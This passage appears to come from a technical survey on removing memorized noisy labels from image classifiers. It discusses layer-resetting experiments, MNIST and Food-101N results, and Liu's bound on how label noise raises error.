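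The closest experiment to such a test on mislabeled data is the layer-resetting experiment of Maini and colleagues. They reset one layer at a time and trained it on clean pictures, which brought back nearly all the wrong labels for most layers. When they repeated the experiment with unusual CIFAR-10 and MNIST pictures whose labels they had not changed, the memorized labels came back whichever layer they reset. Both experiments started from unrepaired networks, so they show how widely memorized labels spread through a network, not how well unlearning removes them. A direct test would repair a noisy model, retrain it on half of the forgotten wrong labels and check whether the other half return. Random wrong labels share no pattern, so the other half should not return in a retrained network.

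### When the wrong labels did little harm

Removing the influence of noisy labels can also leave accuracy almost unchanged, as happened when Maini and colleagues switched off the memorization neurons in their SVHN network. Their MNIST network already scored 99.0% with a tenth of its labels wrong, so a perfect repair could have added at most one point. Handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, which may be why one memorized mistake rarely affects another digit. Feldman and Zhang found only 35 strongly linked pairs of training and test examples in MNIST.

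Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, gives a theoretical reason why the harm varies so much. Suppose a kind of picture appears $l$ times among $n$ training examples, and the network memorizes the mixture of labels it finds there. If two of five similar cats are labeled "dog", it answers "dog" 40% of the time. The added error on new data is then at least of the order of

$$\frac{l^2}{n^2} \times \text{noise rate}$$

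If one kind of picture is ten times as common as another, its lower bound is therefore a hundred times as high. The bound is most useful for common pictures, and Liu needs a different calculation for very rare ones. Liu also proves that two standard corrections applied during training probably help with common pictures but have a real chance of doing worse than plain memorization on rare ones. So wrong labels on rare pictures may be the riskiest to correct, even though they do the least harm.

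An estimated fifth of the labels in Food-101N are wrong, but retraining improved on the noisy model by only 2.9 points. A repair that matched the retrained model would gain no more than that, and any losses on rare dishes would reduce the gain.
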